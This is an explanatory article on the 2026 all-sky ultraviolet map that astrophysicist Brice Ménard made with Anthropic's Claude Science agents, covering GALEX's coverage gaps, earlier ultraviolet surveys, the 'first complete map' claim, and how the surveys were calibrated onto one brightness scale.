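# The 2026 all-sky ultraviolet map made with Claude Science

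## The ultraviolet sky and the project to map all of it

On 8 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a map of the entire sky in ultraviolet light, with an account by the astrophysicist Brice Ménard of how he made it. About two-thirds of the map comes from space telescopes. Ménard had no ultraviolet measurements for the remaining third, which includes much of the Galactic plane (the band of the Milky Way's disc, where bright stars and dust are concentrated). According to IT之家's *首张全天紫外线地图问世* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's research software Claude Science estimated the missing parts from how ultraviolet brightness tracks visible, infrared and radio data in the observed areas.

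*The missing map of the sky* (Ménard, 2026) presents a picture of the sky with the centre of the Galaxy in the middle. The picture combines a far-ultraviolet band near 154 nanometres (billionths of a metre) with a near-ultraviolet band near 232. Further layers label each pixel as measured by an ultraviolet telescope or predicted by a model, and give estimates of the uncertainty. Anyone who uses a value from the map needs these layers, because a measurement and a prediction are different kinds of evidence.

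### Why the telescopes have to be in space

Ultraviolet light has shorter wavelengths than visible light, and the Earth's atmosphere stops most of it. According to NASA's *Ultraviolet Waves* (2016), ozone absorbs about 95 percent of the sun's UV-B, the rays that cause sunburn, and the atmosphere absorbs almost all of the shorter and more harmful UV-C. Both of the map's bands lie in the UV-C range, except for a sliver at the long end of the near-ultraviolet band. A larger telescope on a higher mountain would not help, so agencies have launched ultraviolet telescopes into space, more than a dozen over the decades according to StarDate's *Changing Channels*.

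Ultraviolet telescopes in space can observe hot stars at the wavelengths where they shine most strongly. A star's peak wavelength in nanometres is roughly 2.9 million divided by its surface temperature in kelvins. The Sun, at about 5,800 K, peaks at 500 nanometres, in the middle of the visible range, while a star at 20,000 K peaks at 145 nanometres, in the far ultraviolet. Most stars that hot are massive and use up their fuel within millions of years, so they stay near the clouds where they formed. NASA explains that ultraviolet images of other galaxies mainly show gas clouds with newly formed stars many times heavier than the Sun, while visible-light images of the same galaxies mostly show the yellow and red light of older stars.

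Ultraviolet measurements also separate hot stars from one another, which visible light does poorly. Bianchi, Conti and Shiao (2013), in *The Ultraviolet Sky*, compared a star at 50,000 K with one at 20,000 K. Their ratios of far-ultraviolet to green light differ by about 1.5 magnitudes, a factor of four. (Magnitudes are a logarithmic scale of brightness on which five magnitudes make a factor of 100 and larger numbers mean fainter objects.) Their ratios of green to red light differ by less than 0.15 magnitudes, or about 15 percent, which is no more than a typical measurement error. Not all hot stars are young. White dwarfs, the exposed cores of dead stars, can be extremely hot, and because they give off little visible light they are hard to find except in the ultraviolet.

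Each part of the spectrum shows different matter. Visible light mainly shows stars, Ménard writes. Infrared light shows the glow of dust grains along the Milky Way, radio waves show the hydrogen gas from which new stars form, and X-rays show exploding stars and matter spiralling into black holes. Dust is also visible in the ultraviolet, where it scatters the light of hot stars rather than glowing with its own heat as it does in the infrared. Its ultraviolet brightness therefore depends on both the amount of dust and the light falling on it.

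*Far UV and Optical Emissions from Three Very Large Supernova Remnants* (2021) used large mosaics of ultraviolet images to study the expanding debris of three exploded stars far from the Galactic plane. According to *Anthropic联合天文学家，完成了第一张完整的全天紫外地图* (2026), from the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心, the finished map shows bright dust clouds around young stars and enormous dust rings around bubbles blown by exploding stars. It also shows faint filaments far from the plane, which reflect the light of the whole Galaxy, and, below the plane, the Large and Small Magellanic Clouds, two neighbouring galaxies full of young stars.

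Dust also dims the light of whatever lies behind it. Astronomers call this extinction, and it is much stronger in the ultraviolet than in visible light. They often measure the quantity of dust by its reddening, written E(B−V), which is how many magnitudes more the dust dims blue light than yellow-green light. For typical Milky Way dust, Bianchi and colleagues give a dimming of 8.06 magnitudes in the far-ultraviolet and 7.95 in the near-ultraviolet per magnitude of reddening, compared with about 3.1 in visible light. A cloud with a reddening of 0.5 therefore lets through about a quarter of the visible starlight behind it but only about a fortieth of the ultraviolet. This makes an ultraviolet map rather local. Murthy and Gowtham (2022), in *Time variations in the UV background*, place the origin of the diffuse ultraviolet glow within a few hundred parsecs (about a thousand light-years) of the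 Earth, in a galaxy some hundred times wider.

### What a pixel contains

The map uses the two bands of GALEX, NASA's Galaxy Evolution Explorer, which operated from 2003 to 2013 and supplied most of the measured pixels. Its telescope had a 50-centimetre mirror and a beam splitter that sent the light to two detectors at once. The far-ultraviolet detector covered 134 to 179 nanometres and the near-ultraviolet detector 177 to 283. The figures of 154 and 232 nanometres are effective wavelengths, a kind of weighted average over each band, and they match the values Murthy and Gowtham use. Other papers on GALEX list a far-ultraviolet figure nearer 153, because the average depends on the weighting. Humans cannot see either band, so the colours in any such picture are a convention.

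What the detectors recorded in any direction was a sum:

*recorded brightness = stars and galaxies + diffuse light + zodiacal light + airglow*

Diffuse light is the ultraviolet glow that a telescope does not resolve into separate stars or galaxies. Most of it is starlight scattered by dust between the stars. Murthy and Gowtham list smaller contributions from fluorescing hydrogen molecules and ionized gas, and the blended light of distant galaxies also contributes. Zodiacal light is sunlight scattered by dust inside the solar system. Airglow comes from the Earth's upper atmosphere, chiefly from oxygen atoms, and it reached GALEX because some of that atmosphere lay above the satellite's low orbit.

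The first two terms depend only on where the telescope points. Zodiacal light and airglow also depend on when it observes, so they have to be removed from a map of the sky. The Sun gives off so little light below about 200 nanometres that zodiacal light adds less than 5 photon units to the far-ultraviolet, according to *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX* (2010). (A photon unit is one photon per second per square centimetre of detector, per steradian of sky and per ångström of wavelength; an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.) *The Galaxy Evolution Explorer*, a paper on the mission's design, identifies zodiacal light as the main source of background in the near-ultraviolet. Murthy and Gowtham found that near-ultraviolet zodiacal light changed by up to 200 photon units over about ten days, and think that variations in the Sun's ultraviolet output are the most likely cause.

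Airglow affects both bands. Murthy (2013), in *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Foreground*, studied it using about 14 million readings per band of the total count rate on GALEX's detectors. One part is lowest at local midnight on the satellite's track and rises roughly with the square of the time from midnight. Another part depends on the angle between the target and the Sun, and is harder to remove because nothing in the data separates it from the real glow of the sky. Murthy had to assume a real background of 300 photon units, which puts the airglow at midnight at about 220 units in the far-ultraviolet and 350 in the near-ultraviolet, with an ambiguity of 100 to 200 units that only spectra could resolve.

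Leftover airglow matters most in the darkest parts of the map. Murthy and Gowtham give a mean far-ultraviolet background of 2,440 photon units in a field 25 degrees from the Galactic plane, and 440 in Virgo, near the Galactic pole. An airglow error of 100 units would be about 4 percent of the first and 23 percent of the second.

There is also some dispute over what the diffuse light is. *The Mystery of the Cosmic Diffuse Ultraviolet Background Radiation* (2014) tests and rejects the hypothesis that practically all of the far-ultraviolet glow is starlight scattered by dust, though it grants that some of it certainly is, for example near the bright star Spica. This matters for a map that fills its gaps by prediction, because if part of the glow has some other source, the positions of dust and stars are an incomplete guide to it.

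### Where GALEX could not look

GALEX made about 38,000 observations and covered roughly two-thirds of the sky. It avoided the rest to protect its detectors, which counted single photons and could be damaged by too strong a stream from one star. For most of the mission, the operators limited the count from any one source to 5,000 per second in the far-ultraviolet and 30,000 in the near-ultraviolet. According to Bianchi and colleagues, these limits correspond to magnitudes of about 9.6 and 9. A hot star at that limit is too faint to see with the naked eye. *The Galaxy Evolution Explorer* reports that half of the sky was off limits early in the mission, when the limit was 5,000 counts per second for the detectors generally.

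The operators worked around this by positioning each field of view so that no forbidden star fell inside it. The field was a circle about 1.2 degrees across, more than twice the width of the full Moon. Such circles fit between the bright stars over much of the sky, but often not near the Galactic plane, where whole regions went unobserved. The total light in the field, from stars and diffuse glow together, was also limited, and Murthy attributes the loss of Orion and the Magellanic Clouds in the original mission to this limit. The scientific programme also favoured fields away from the plane, because GALEX was mainly a mission to study galaxies and few outside galaxies are visible through the plane's dust, according to the 2021 paper on supernova remnants.

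Near the end of the mission, the operators relaxed the limits and observed parts of the plane and the Magellanic Clouds. The far-ultraviolet detector had already failed in May 2009, so these late observations were only in the near-ultraviolet (Bianchi, Shiao and Thilker, 2017, *Revised Catalog of GALEX Ultraviolet Sources. I. The All-sky Survey*). The gap in far-ultraviolet coverage therefore stayed larger than the one in the near-ultraviolet. NASA's Swift satellite and FIMS/SPEAR, a Korean-led far-ultraviolet instrument, filled some of the gaps but left several open.

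The gaps are not a random sample of the sky, because whether GALEX observed a place depended largely on how bright it was in the ultraviolet, the quantity the map is meant to show. *Dust-Scattered Ultraviolet Halos around Bright Stars* (2010) reports that GALEX had observed near only six of the 50 brightest ultraviolet stars in the sky. A model that does well on the places GALEX observed may therefore not do as well in the gaps.

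The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a bright star always has a bright glow around it. Its search for halos of scattered light found no excess near Sirius, even with data as close as two degrees from the star, and none near Adhara, where the nearest data were three degrees away. A star lights up dust only if there is dust in the right place. A model trained on few observations close to bright stars has had little chance to learn when a halo appears, and most of the bright stars are in the unobserved third of the sky.

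### Ménard's reasons for making the map

Ménard is an astrophysicist at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at Anthropic. In 2022 the university announced his chart of the observable universe, built from two decades of Sloan Digital Sky Survey data, as SciTechDaily's *New Map of the Universe Displays Span of Entire Cosmos* (2022) reported. Because he works for Anthropic, his post on the ultraviolet project is both an expert's account of work in his own field and a company's account of its own product, published on its own website.

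Ménard gives teaching as his motive. He often opens his astrophysics course by showing students the same sky at different wavelengths. His visible, infrared and radio maps are complete, but the ultraviolet map had a hole that he had to apologize for, as 赛博禅心 retells it. Astronomers could in principle have joined the existing surveys together, but this required slow, pixel-by-pixel calibration, and there was always more pressing research to do.

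Students using the map in a classroom need to see where the dust clouds and star-forming regions are and how the ultraviolet sky compares with the sky at other wavelengths, so filling gaps with plausible values is far better than leaving them blank. But an astronomer who wants the brightness of a particular cloud in the Galactic plane needs a measurement, or at least an error estimate that is valid there.

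In the summer of 2026, Ménard gave the task to Claude Science, a program in which Anthropic's AI model Claude coordinates agents that run analyses. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search.

The instruction was to find all the ultraviolet data available, put them on one scale, and fill in the parts of the sky that no ultraviolet telescope had observed. The agents gathered the public surveys from the web. They removed internal inconsistencies and glare around bright stars from each survey, and aligned them all to the same resolution, coordinates and brightness scale. A model then predicted the background in the gaps. Claude added more than 100 million stars to this background, estimating their ultraviolet brightnesses from visible-light measurements by the European satellite Gaia. In the final map, GALEX measurements take precedence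 over everything else and predictions have the lowest priority. Each pixel is labeled as a measurement or a prediction.

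## Earlier ultraviolet maps and the claim to be the first complete one

Anthropic presents Ménard's map as the first complete map of the sky in ultraviolet light. Whether it is the first depends on what a complete map has to contain. A European satellite scanned the whole sky in the ultraviolet in the early 1970s, and a Korean instrument later covered about 80 percent of it. These surveys contradict 赛博禅心's statement that no ultraviolet telescope had ever seen about a third of the sky, and IT之家's report that the third GALEX missed had no earlier ultraviolet observations.

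### From TD-1 to GALEX

Ultraviolet astronomy began in the 1950s with rocket flights that each gave about five minutes of observing. A Geiger counter on a rocket mapped roughly half the sky on 1 March 1970, in a band from 142.5 to 164 nanometres, according to Brosch's late-1990s review, *Ultraviolet Sky Surveys*. The map was coarse, with a resolution of about 10 degrees, or twenty times the width of the full Moon.

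The TD-1 satellite, launched in March 1972 by the forerunner of the European Space Agency, made the first ultraviolet survey of the whole sky with reasonable depth and detail. Its 27.5-centimetre telescope measured stars in four bands: 135–175, 175–215 and 215–255 nanometres, and one near 274 nanometres. The shortest-wavelength band is almost the same as GALEX's far-ultraviolet band. The 1978 catalogue lists 31,215 stars whose signal was more than ten times the noise in all four bands. An unpublished version with looser limits lists 58,012.

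TD-1 could measure the stars that GALEX had to avoid because they were too bright. Brosch reports that TD-1's readings were probably unreliable for stars fainter than about magnitude 11.6 in the far-ultraviolet. GALEX's safety limit for most of its mission was about magnitude 9.6, so the stars it avoided were well within TD-1's range. But GALEX's all-sky survey reached about magnitude 20, some 2,000 times fainter than TD-1's limit. Brosch compares the TD-1 catalogue to what astronomers knew of the visible sky in the early days of photography, a century earlier.

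The diffuse ultraviolet light between the stars took longer to map than the stars themselves. *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX* describes attempts with TD-1 and two later satellites, whose instruments were not optimized for the task. The first instrument designed for it was NUVIEWS, a rocket experiment with results published in 2001. It mapped about a quarter of the sky, using four narrow bands between 145 and 174 nanometres that helped to separate starlight scattered by dust from the glow of hydrogen molecules and hot gas.

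FIMS/SPEAR, which flew on STSAT-1, the first Korean astronomy satellite, covered much more of the sky. Its slit was more than 7 degrees long and about 4 arcminutes wide (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across). By sweeping the slit from one pole of the Earth's orbit to the other, it observed about 80 percent of the sky between 135 and 175 nanometres, with a resolution of 10 arcminutes, according to *Comparison of the Diffuse Halpha and FUV Continuum Backgrounds* (2011). To remove stars, the team treated any spot much brighter than its surroundings as a star and discarded all light within 3 arcminutes of it, according to *Observation of the Far-ultraviolet Continuum Background with SPEAR/FIMS* (2010).

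Further maps of the diffuse light used GALEX data. *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX* covered almost 75 percent of the sky in both bands. Hamden, Schiminovich and Seibert (2013), in *The Diffuse Galactic Far-Ultraviolet Sky*, covered 65 percent in the far-ultraviolet only, but in much finer detail. Murthy (2014), in *GALEX Diffuse Observations of the Sky*, then mapped both bands from the final data release at a resolution of 6 arcminutes. Bianchi and colleagues catalogued the stars and galaxies.

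| Survey | Published | Wavelengths (nm) | Detail | Share of sky | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-1 (Brosch) | 1978 | 135–255 and about 274 | aperture up to 12′ × 17′ | all | bright stars |
| NUVIEWS | 2001 | 145–174, four narrow bands | 5–10′ | about 25% | diffuse light |
| FIMS/SPEAR | 2010 | 135–175 | 10′ | about 80% | diffuse light |
| GALEX (*Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX*) | 2010 | 135–175 and 175–285 | 30′ | almost 75% | diffuse light |
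| GALEX (Hamden and colleagues) | 2013 | 134–179 | 3.4′ pixels | 65% | diffuse light |
| GALEX (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2013 | 134–179 and 177–283 | about 5″ | 54% | stars and galaxies |

### Why GALEX's coverage has several values

Published figures for GALEX's sky coverage differ mostly because people count coverage in different ways. A GALEX map from 2013 covers less of the sky than one from 2010, even though the satellite kept observing in between. Other published figures are higher than either, reaching about 85 percent.

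The 2010 map used one background value for each observation, so the whole circular field of view, 1.25 degrees across, counted as covered. Hamden and colleagues instead divided the sky into 12.6 million pixels, each about 3.4 arcminutes on a side, which is small enough that the narrow gaps between neighbouring circles count as missing. In an intermediate step, they placed 12,288 evenly spaced points on the sky, and 10,019 of them had at least one usable GALEX field within 3 degrees. Counted this way, the data would cover 82 percent of the sky, while the same data gave 65 percent in the final map. A coarse count like this could produce a figure like 85 percent.

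Sky coverage also depends on how the edges of each image are treated. For the 2014 map, Murthy kept only the central circle of each image, with a radius of half a degree, because detector defects and scattered light from nearby stars spoiled the outer part. The full field had a radius of about 0.6 degrees, so this cut alone removes about 30 percent of its area. Bianchi and colleagues made the same cut and used only fields observed with both detectors on. Their 28,707 all-sky survey fields cover 22,080 square degrees, or 54 percent of the sky.

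Coverage also depends on the band and the data release. Near-ultraviolet coverage is larger, partly because power problems interrupted the far-ultraviolet detector even before it failed. *Diffuse Radiation from the Aquila Rift* (2015) reports 258 near-ultraviolet observations and 227 far-ultraviolet ones in a region about 10 degrees from the Galactic plane. Hamden and colleagues used only the all-sky survey from the sixth data release, which left out GALEX's longer exposures of selected fields. Murthy used the final release, which contains 44,843 observations of all kinds.

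None of these choices changes where the large gaps are. In the map by Hamden and colleagues, coverage averages 81 percent more than 25 degrees from the Galactic plane and drops below 75 percent closer in. The missing area is large enough to bias an average over the sky. Hamden and colleagues compared their map with the one from FIMS/SPEAR after multiplying each brightness by the sine of its Galactic latitude, which roughly cancels the general brightening towards the plane. The resulting median was 451 photon units for GALEX and 525 for FIMS/SPEAR. They attribute the difference of about 14 percent to bright regions that GALEX did not observe.

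### GALEX's late observations of the plane

The operators kept GALEX away from the Galactic plane until near the end of the mission. In *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Background Close to the Galactic Plane*, Murthy, Henry and Overduin (2020) argue that this ban rested partly on a mistake. Dust near the plane is not transparent in the ultraviolet and blocks light from behind it, so the diffuse light stops getting brighter close to the plane. Mission planners expected the light to follow a cosecant law, in which brightness is proportional to one divided by the sine of the latitude. A flat, transparent layer of dust would produce this pattern, because a line of sight closer to the plane passes through more dust. With the far-ultraviolet slope of 545 photon units from the 2010 map, the law gives about 3,100 units at 10 degrees from the plane and about 31,000 at 1 degree.

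Murthy and colleagues supported this with old data from the two Voyager spacecraft, whose ultraviolet spectrometers observed the sky during the flights between planets. Of 292 Voyager observations of the background near 110 nanometres and within 10 degrees of the plane, 206 were fainter than 5,000 photon units and only 47 were brighter than 10,000, though bright stars were still a real danger.

The Voyager targets also allow a rough estimate of how much of the plane GALEX eventually reached. Its near-ultraviolet observations cover 125 of them, a little over 40 percent, and its far-ultraviolet observations cover 19, about 7 percent. The estimate is rough because Voyager's targets are not a random sample of the plane. The plane is also underrepresented in Murthy's public tables. Of the 232 million background readings, 12.7 million, or 5.5 percent, lie within 10 degrees of the plane, a strip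 that makes up 17 percent of the sky.

Bianchi (2014) reports in *The Galaxy Evolution Explorer (GALEX)* that GALEX's survey of the Magellanic Clouds eventually covered at least 1,250 fields around the Large Cloud and about 400 around the Small Cloud, with only near-ultraviolet data for the central regions.

NASA stopped funding GALEX in 2012, and private money from institutions kept it running until June 2013. During this phase, called CAUSE (Complete All-Sky UV Survey Extension), the satellite scanned some bright areas near the galactic plane in strips. These scans were still missing from the public archive when Bianchi wrote in 2014. *The GFCAT* (Million, St. Clair and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue of variable ultraviolet sources, also left out the CAUSE phase.

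It is not clear whether Ménard's map uses the late observations. The agents collected public data, and most of the late near-ultraviolet images have been public for over a decade. However, 赛博禅心's retelling describes GALEX as avoiding the entire plane and mentions only Swift and FIMS/SPEAR as filling gaps. It also puts the number of GALEX observations at about 38,000, nearly 7,000 fewer than in the final release. The missing observations might be the late fields or repeated exposures of places that GALEX had already covered. Someone could check by comparing the map's pixel labels with the positions in Murthy's tables, which can be downloaded from MAST's *All-Sky Mapping of the UV Diffuse Radiation As Observed by GALEX*. If near-ultraviolet pixels are labelled "predicted" where GALEX took good late data, the map relies on a model where it could have used a measurement.

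### What "first complete" can mean

If a map is complete when a telescope has scanned the whole sky for it, TD-1 produced one half a century earlier, though only of bright stars. The *Atlas of the Ultraviolet Sky*, which Henry and colleagues published in 1988, used TD-1 data to plot the sky at 156.6 nanometres next to the visible sky. Brosch notes that for some of the fainter objects, the atlas gives an ultraviolet brightness calculated from visible light, as Ménard's map does for more than 100 million stars.

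The ultraviolet covers a wide range of wavelengths, and other missions have mapped parts of it outside the two bands that Ménard used. NASA has an all-sky map from the first six months of EUVE, a satellite launched in 1992 to observe the extreme ultraviolet, at wavelengths several times shorter than GALEX's. That map has dark strips where data are missing. *New Horizons' new map of the galaxy* (2025) reports that in 2023 the New Horizons spacecraft, far beyond Pluto, scanned roughly 83 percent of the sky in a single wavelength that hydrogen emits and scatters.

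The claim is reasonable within the far- and near-ultraviolet bands. None of the earlier maps shows stars and diffuse light together over the whole sky in both bands, and none goes nearly as faint as GALEX without leaving large holes. The new map is complete in the sense that every pixel has a value, but about a third of the map is predicted rather than measured, as Ménard states in the caption.

The stronger wording in the Chinese reports wrongly equates "predicted" with "never observed". FIMS/SPEAR alone observed about 80 percent of the sky in the far-ultraviolet, so at most about a fifth of the sky can lack a far-ultraviolet observation, and TD-1 had measured bright stars there too. FIMS/SPEAR recorded nothing in most of the near-ultraviolet band, so a pixel could have a far-ultraviolet measurement and still need a near-ultraviolet prediction. A pixel could also have a measurement that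 was too coarse or too noisy to use. For a region in the predicted third, it is therefore worth searching the older archives before relying on the model's value.

In the debate over whether ultraviolet surveys are worth their cost, some astronomers argued in the 1990s that a new survey would teach them little because they could infer the ultraviolet sky from good visible-light data. Brosch thought this was only approximately correct, and that such predictions were mainly useful for finding objects that deviate from them, which may point to new physics. Astronomers need another telescope to find such objects, because a predicted pixel cannot reveal them. At the end of October 2026, NASA moved ahead with UVEX, a telescope meant to make the first deep ultraviolet map of the whole sky, according to NEWSru.co.il's *NASA создаст первую подробную ультрафиолетовую карту всего звездного неба* (2026).

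## Putting several surveys on one brightness scale

Two GALEX exposures of the same dark patch of sky, taken on different nights, give different brightnesses because the airglow and zodiacal light in front of the patch have changed. Measurements from different instruments vary even more, since the instruments also differ in sharpness, units and wavelength range. A map made by laying such images side by side would show their outlines along with the sky.

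To avoid this, Claude's agents cleaned each survey, calibrated the instruments against one another and aligned the data. According to 赛博禅心, the post's flow diagram uses cylinders for public data, blue boxes for steps Claude carried out by fixed rules, purple boxes for parts it learned by statistical methods, and green boxes for the merging and the finished map. This retelling doesn't include formulas, but earlier GALEX papers do, and they also show how large an error each step can leave.

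### Cleaning a single image

The 44,843 observations in Murthy's 2014 data set consist of 100,864 exposures, or visits. No visit lasted much longer than 1,000 seconds, because the satellite was in a low orbit. Most observations were a single visit of about 100 seconds, and longer ones were split into several visits. Murthy cleaned each visit separately because the foreground (airglow and zodiacal light) changes from one visit to the next.

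He first masked every star and galaxy that GALEX had detected in the field, then averaged the remaining pixels in blocks of 80 by 80, each 2 arcminutes wide. This was necessary because a short exposure collected few photons. For a glow of 100 photon units and an exposure of 100 seconds, the counting noise in one original far-ultraviolet pixel is 1,200 units, twelve times the signal. In a block, the noise is 18 units in the far-ultraviolet and 8 in the near-ultraviolet.

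Some of a star's light spreads beyond any mask. Murthy estimates this at less than 2 percent of the star's light and ignores it, which is reasonable for most stars but less safe for the brightest. A glow of 100 photon units produces about 350 counts per second over the whole far-ultraviolet field. If 2 percent of the light from a star at GALEX's usual safety limit of 5,000 counts per second escaped the mask, it would add 100 counts per second, equivalent to a glow of about 29 photon units averaged over the field and much more near the star. A wider mask would remove this glare, but it would also remove any starlight that dust scatters near the star.

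Sensitivity also varied across each detector. Murthy added up many randomly chosen fields, which should average out to an even glow, and found the edges of the far-ultraviolet images about 5 percent too bright. In the near-ultraviolet, the variation reached 10 percent, probably because the detector had a shiny edge that scattered light. Murthy divided the images by a curve fitted to this pattern, which left less than 2 percent of unevenness within half a degree of the centre. That can still be nearly 40 photon units in a near-ultraviolet field at 2,000 units.

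Only then did he subtract the foreground, as a single number for each visit and band. For the airglow he used

*airglow = 2000 × e^(−A²)*

where A is the angle between the Sun and the target in radians and the result is in photon units. The formula gives about 170 units at 90 degrees from the Sun and 25 at 120 degrees. For zodiacal light, which matters only in the near-ultraviolet, he multiplied its known visible-light pattern by 0.63. A fixed pattern cannot follow changes in the Sun's ultraviolet output. The swings of up to 200 units that Murthy and Gowtham found amount to about 15 percent of the zodiacal light, so they can remain in the data after the subtraction.

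A single foreground value per visit is enough if the foreground brightens the whole field equally. *Observations of Diffuse Ultraviolet Emission from Draco* (2010) states that the foreground changes an image's overall level but not its structure. Airglow changes during a visit, as *GALEX Observations of Diffuse UV Radiation at High Spatial Resolution* (2008) reports, but an exposure records only the total. That paper added up the airglow over each visit and found an average contribution of about 85 photon units in the far-ultraviolet. The Draco paper calculated airglow from the local time and the Sun's radio output, with an uncertainty of about 50 units.

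GALEX observed many places more than once, which allowed Murthy to test his corrections. After a perfect subtraction, every visit to a place would give the same brightness. The typical scatter between visits was about 20 photon units in the far-ultraviolet and 40 in the near-ultraviolet. This test can detect only errors that vary between visits, so the visits would still agree if the formula were 100 units too low every time.

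### Matching sharpness, units and wavelengths

FIMS/SPEAR's map has a resolution of 10 arcminutes, while Murthy's GALEX blocks are 2 arcminutes wide. Nobody can reliably sharpen the coarser map, so a fair comparison requires blurring the GALEX data. The squares of the widths of successive bell-shaped blurs add, so the extra blur needed is √(10² − 2²), or about 9.8 arcminutes. A square of 10 by 10 arcminutes holds 25 of Murthy's blocks, and the blur removes most of the detail within it.

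The GALEX images can be blurred for the comparison only, with the sharp versions used in the final map. The regions filled from FIMS/SPEAR then look smoother than their surroundings, and a reader could mistake the change in texture for a change in the dust. Using the coarser resolution for the whole map makes the texture even but removes most of GALEX's fine detail. 赛博禅心 reports that the agents used one resolution but doesn't give its value.

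The relative brightness of the two bands depends on the units, because a photon at 154 nanometres carries about 1.5 times the energy of one at 232. A patch of sky with the same number of photon units in both bands is 1.5 times brighter in the far-ultraviolet when measured as energy per ångström of wavelength, but 1.5 times brighter in the near-ultraviolet when measured as energy per unit of frequency, which many astronomers prefer. Combining two surveys without converting their units can therefore give a sky colour that is wrong by a factor of more than two.

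Converting between wavelength ranges is harder, since the right factor depends on the spectrum of the light. FIMS/SPEAR's range is almost the same as GALEX's far-ultraviolet band, so the adjustment is small. Swift's ultraviolet telescope observes only wavelengths longer than about 170 nanometres, and its filters differ from GALEX's. It can fill gaps in the near-ultraviolet, but only with an assumption about the spectrum. Murthy found that the ratio between GALEX's two bands changes with distance from the Galactic plane, even though brightness in the two bands is closely correlated. A conversion factor derived far from the plane may therefore be wrong close to it, where most of the gaps are.

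After these conversions, astronomers can calibrate one instrument against another by fitting a straight line to the places that both observed:

*other survey = g × GALEX + b*

Here g corrects for a difference in sensitivity and b for a difference in background. FIMS/SPEAR covered about 80 percent of the sky and GALEX about 65 percent in the far-ultraviolet, so they overlap on at least 45 percent of the sky, which is plenty for a fit. But GALEX avoided the brightest regions, so the fit relies on sky that is fainter than the gaps it is meant to fill. A 5 percent error in g changes the value for a region of 440 photon units by 22 units, and for a region of 10,000 photon units by 500.

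The images must also go onto a common grid. *Broadband Intensity Tomography* (Chiang, Ménard and Schiminovich, 2018) used HEALPix, a standard scheme that divides the sphere into cells of equal area, so that an average over cells is also an average over the sky. Its grid would need about 201 million cells, each 50 arcseconds wide, to cover the whole sky. The data came from Murthy's 2-arcminute blocks, so five or six neighbouring cells often hold the same measurement. Counting those cells as independent would underestimate the noise.

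### Finding the offsets from overlapping images

Foreground formulas leave errors of tens of photon units, and comparing the images with one another can reduce them. The standard method assumes that

*I(i,p) = S(p) + A(i) + noise*

where I(i,p) is the brightness that image i records at pixel p, S(p) is the real brightness of the sky there, and A(i) is an offset that affects the whole image. Where images i and j overlap, both contain the same S(p). Subtracting one from the other leaves A(i) − A(j) and some noise. A program then looks for the offsets that minimise

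*Σ [(I(i,p) − A(i)) − (I(j,p) − A(j))]²*

summed over every pair of overlapping images and every pixel they share. Pixels with less noise usually get more weight.

Suppose that three images overlap. On average, image 1 reads 80 units higher than image 2, and image 3 reads 30 units higher than image 2. Image 1 should then read 50 units higher than image 3, but the measured difference in the pixels they share is 56. If all three comparisons have equal weight, the best fit spreads the 6-unit mismatch evenly. In that fit, image 1 is 82 units above image 2 and 54 above image 3, and image 3 is 28 above image 2. Each fitted difference is still 2 units from the measured one, which gives a rough idea of the remaining error.

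With tens of thousands of images, small errors can add up across the sky. If each link in a single chain of images has an independent error of 5 units, the error after 90 links is 5 × √90, or about 47 units. In real surveys, many chains connect any two images, and the fit averages over them, so the error grows more slowly. It grows fastest where the images form narrow strips between gaps.

The number of GALEX observations gives a rough estimate of how much the images overlap. A field 1.2 degrees across covers π × 0.6², or 1.13 square degrees, so 38,000 fields add up to about 43,000 square degrees. The 2010 GALEX map used a diameter of 1.25 degrees, which gives 1.23 square degrees per field and nearly 47,000 in total. Two-thirds of the sky's 41,253 square degrees is about 27,500, so the average covered point lies in 1.6 or 1.7 images, depending on the diameter.

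Those images are spread unevenly because GALEX returned to some fields many times. Repeated images of one field count towards the average but don't link that field to its neighbours. Exposure times also differ. According to the Space Telescope Science Institute tutorial *Surveying dust structure via GALEX MIS*, the medium-depth survey covered 1,000 square degrees with 1,500-second exposures. These are about 15 times as long as a typical all-sky exposure, which reduces the counting noise nearly fourfold.

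Much of the useful overlap is at the edges of the fields, where the images are worst. A honeycomb pattern covers a surface with the fewest equal circles, and about a fifth of the surface lies in two circles. For fields 1.2 degrees across, this puts neighbouring centres 1.04 degrees apart. Both Murthy and Chiang and colleagues kept only the central part of each field, 1 degree across, to avoid defects. In a perfect honeycomb with that spacing, the trimmed fields would not touch. GALEX's real pattern was less regular, but trimming reduces the total area of 38,000 fields to about 29,800 square degrees, which is only 1.1 times two-thirds of the sky.

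One can use the edges of the images to find the offsets and then leave those edges out of the map. This works fairly well if neighbouring images have the same defect, because a 10 percent excess at both edges largely cancels in the subtraction. But this cancellation also keeps the overlap fit from revealing the defect, and any edges left in the map appear as bright rims.

### The undetermined zero level

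The overlap method finds only differences between offsets. Add a constant c to the whole sky and subtract it from every offset, and the predicted readings stay the same:

*(S(p) + c) + (A(i) − c) = S(p) + A(i)*

More images do not determine the constant c, because it cancels in every one of them. Astronomers have to fix it with outside information or a convention, such as setting the average offset to zero. Each band has its own unknown constant, and so does each group of images with no overlaps connecting it to the rest. Such groups could well exist near the Galactic plane, where GALEX's coverage has gaps.

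A wrong constant changes the ratios between brightnesses but not the differences. Murthy and Gowtham's field near the plane, at 2,440 photon units, is 5.5 times as bright as their field in Virgo, at 440. If 100 units of both values were leftover airglow, the real ratio would be 6.9, while the difference would still be 2,000. The error would hardly matter to a student looking for dust clouds, but an astronomer calculating how much of the light near a star the dust scatters could get a noticeably wrong answer, especially in the dark parts of the sky.

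Murthy's foreground formulas predict each offset from the conditions of the observation, so they don't depend on overlaps, but they still leave the zero level uncertain by the 100 to 200 photon units that Murthy reported in 2013. That is a large fraction of the 200 to 300 units that earlier instruments measured even near the Galactic poles, where there is little dust. Astronomers disagree over how much of this glow comes from distant galaxies and how much from the Milky Way. For the 2010 map, *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX* estimated a total uncertainty of about 300 units, which includes real variation within each field as well as foreground errors.

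Ménard had worked around the zero level before, in a study with Chiang and colleagues. They wanted to find the distances, and so the times in the universe's history, from which the background of ultraviolet light from other galaxies comes. They measured how closely small variations in the GALEX images follow the positions of about 1.5 million galaxies and quasars at known distances. Airglow and the Milky Way's dust do not follow those positions, so they add noise to the result without biasing it. The team could therefore subtract each image's median brightness, which removed the offset together with the average glow of the sky in that field.

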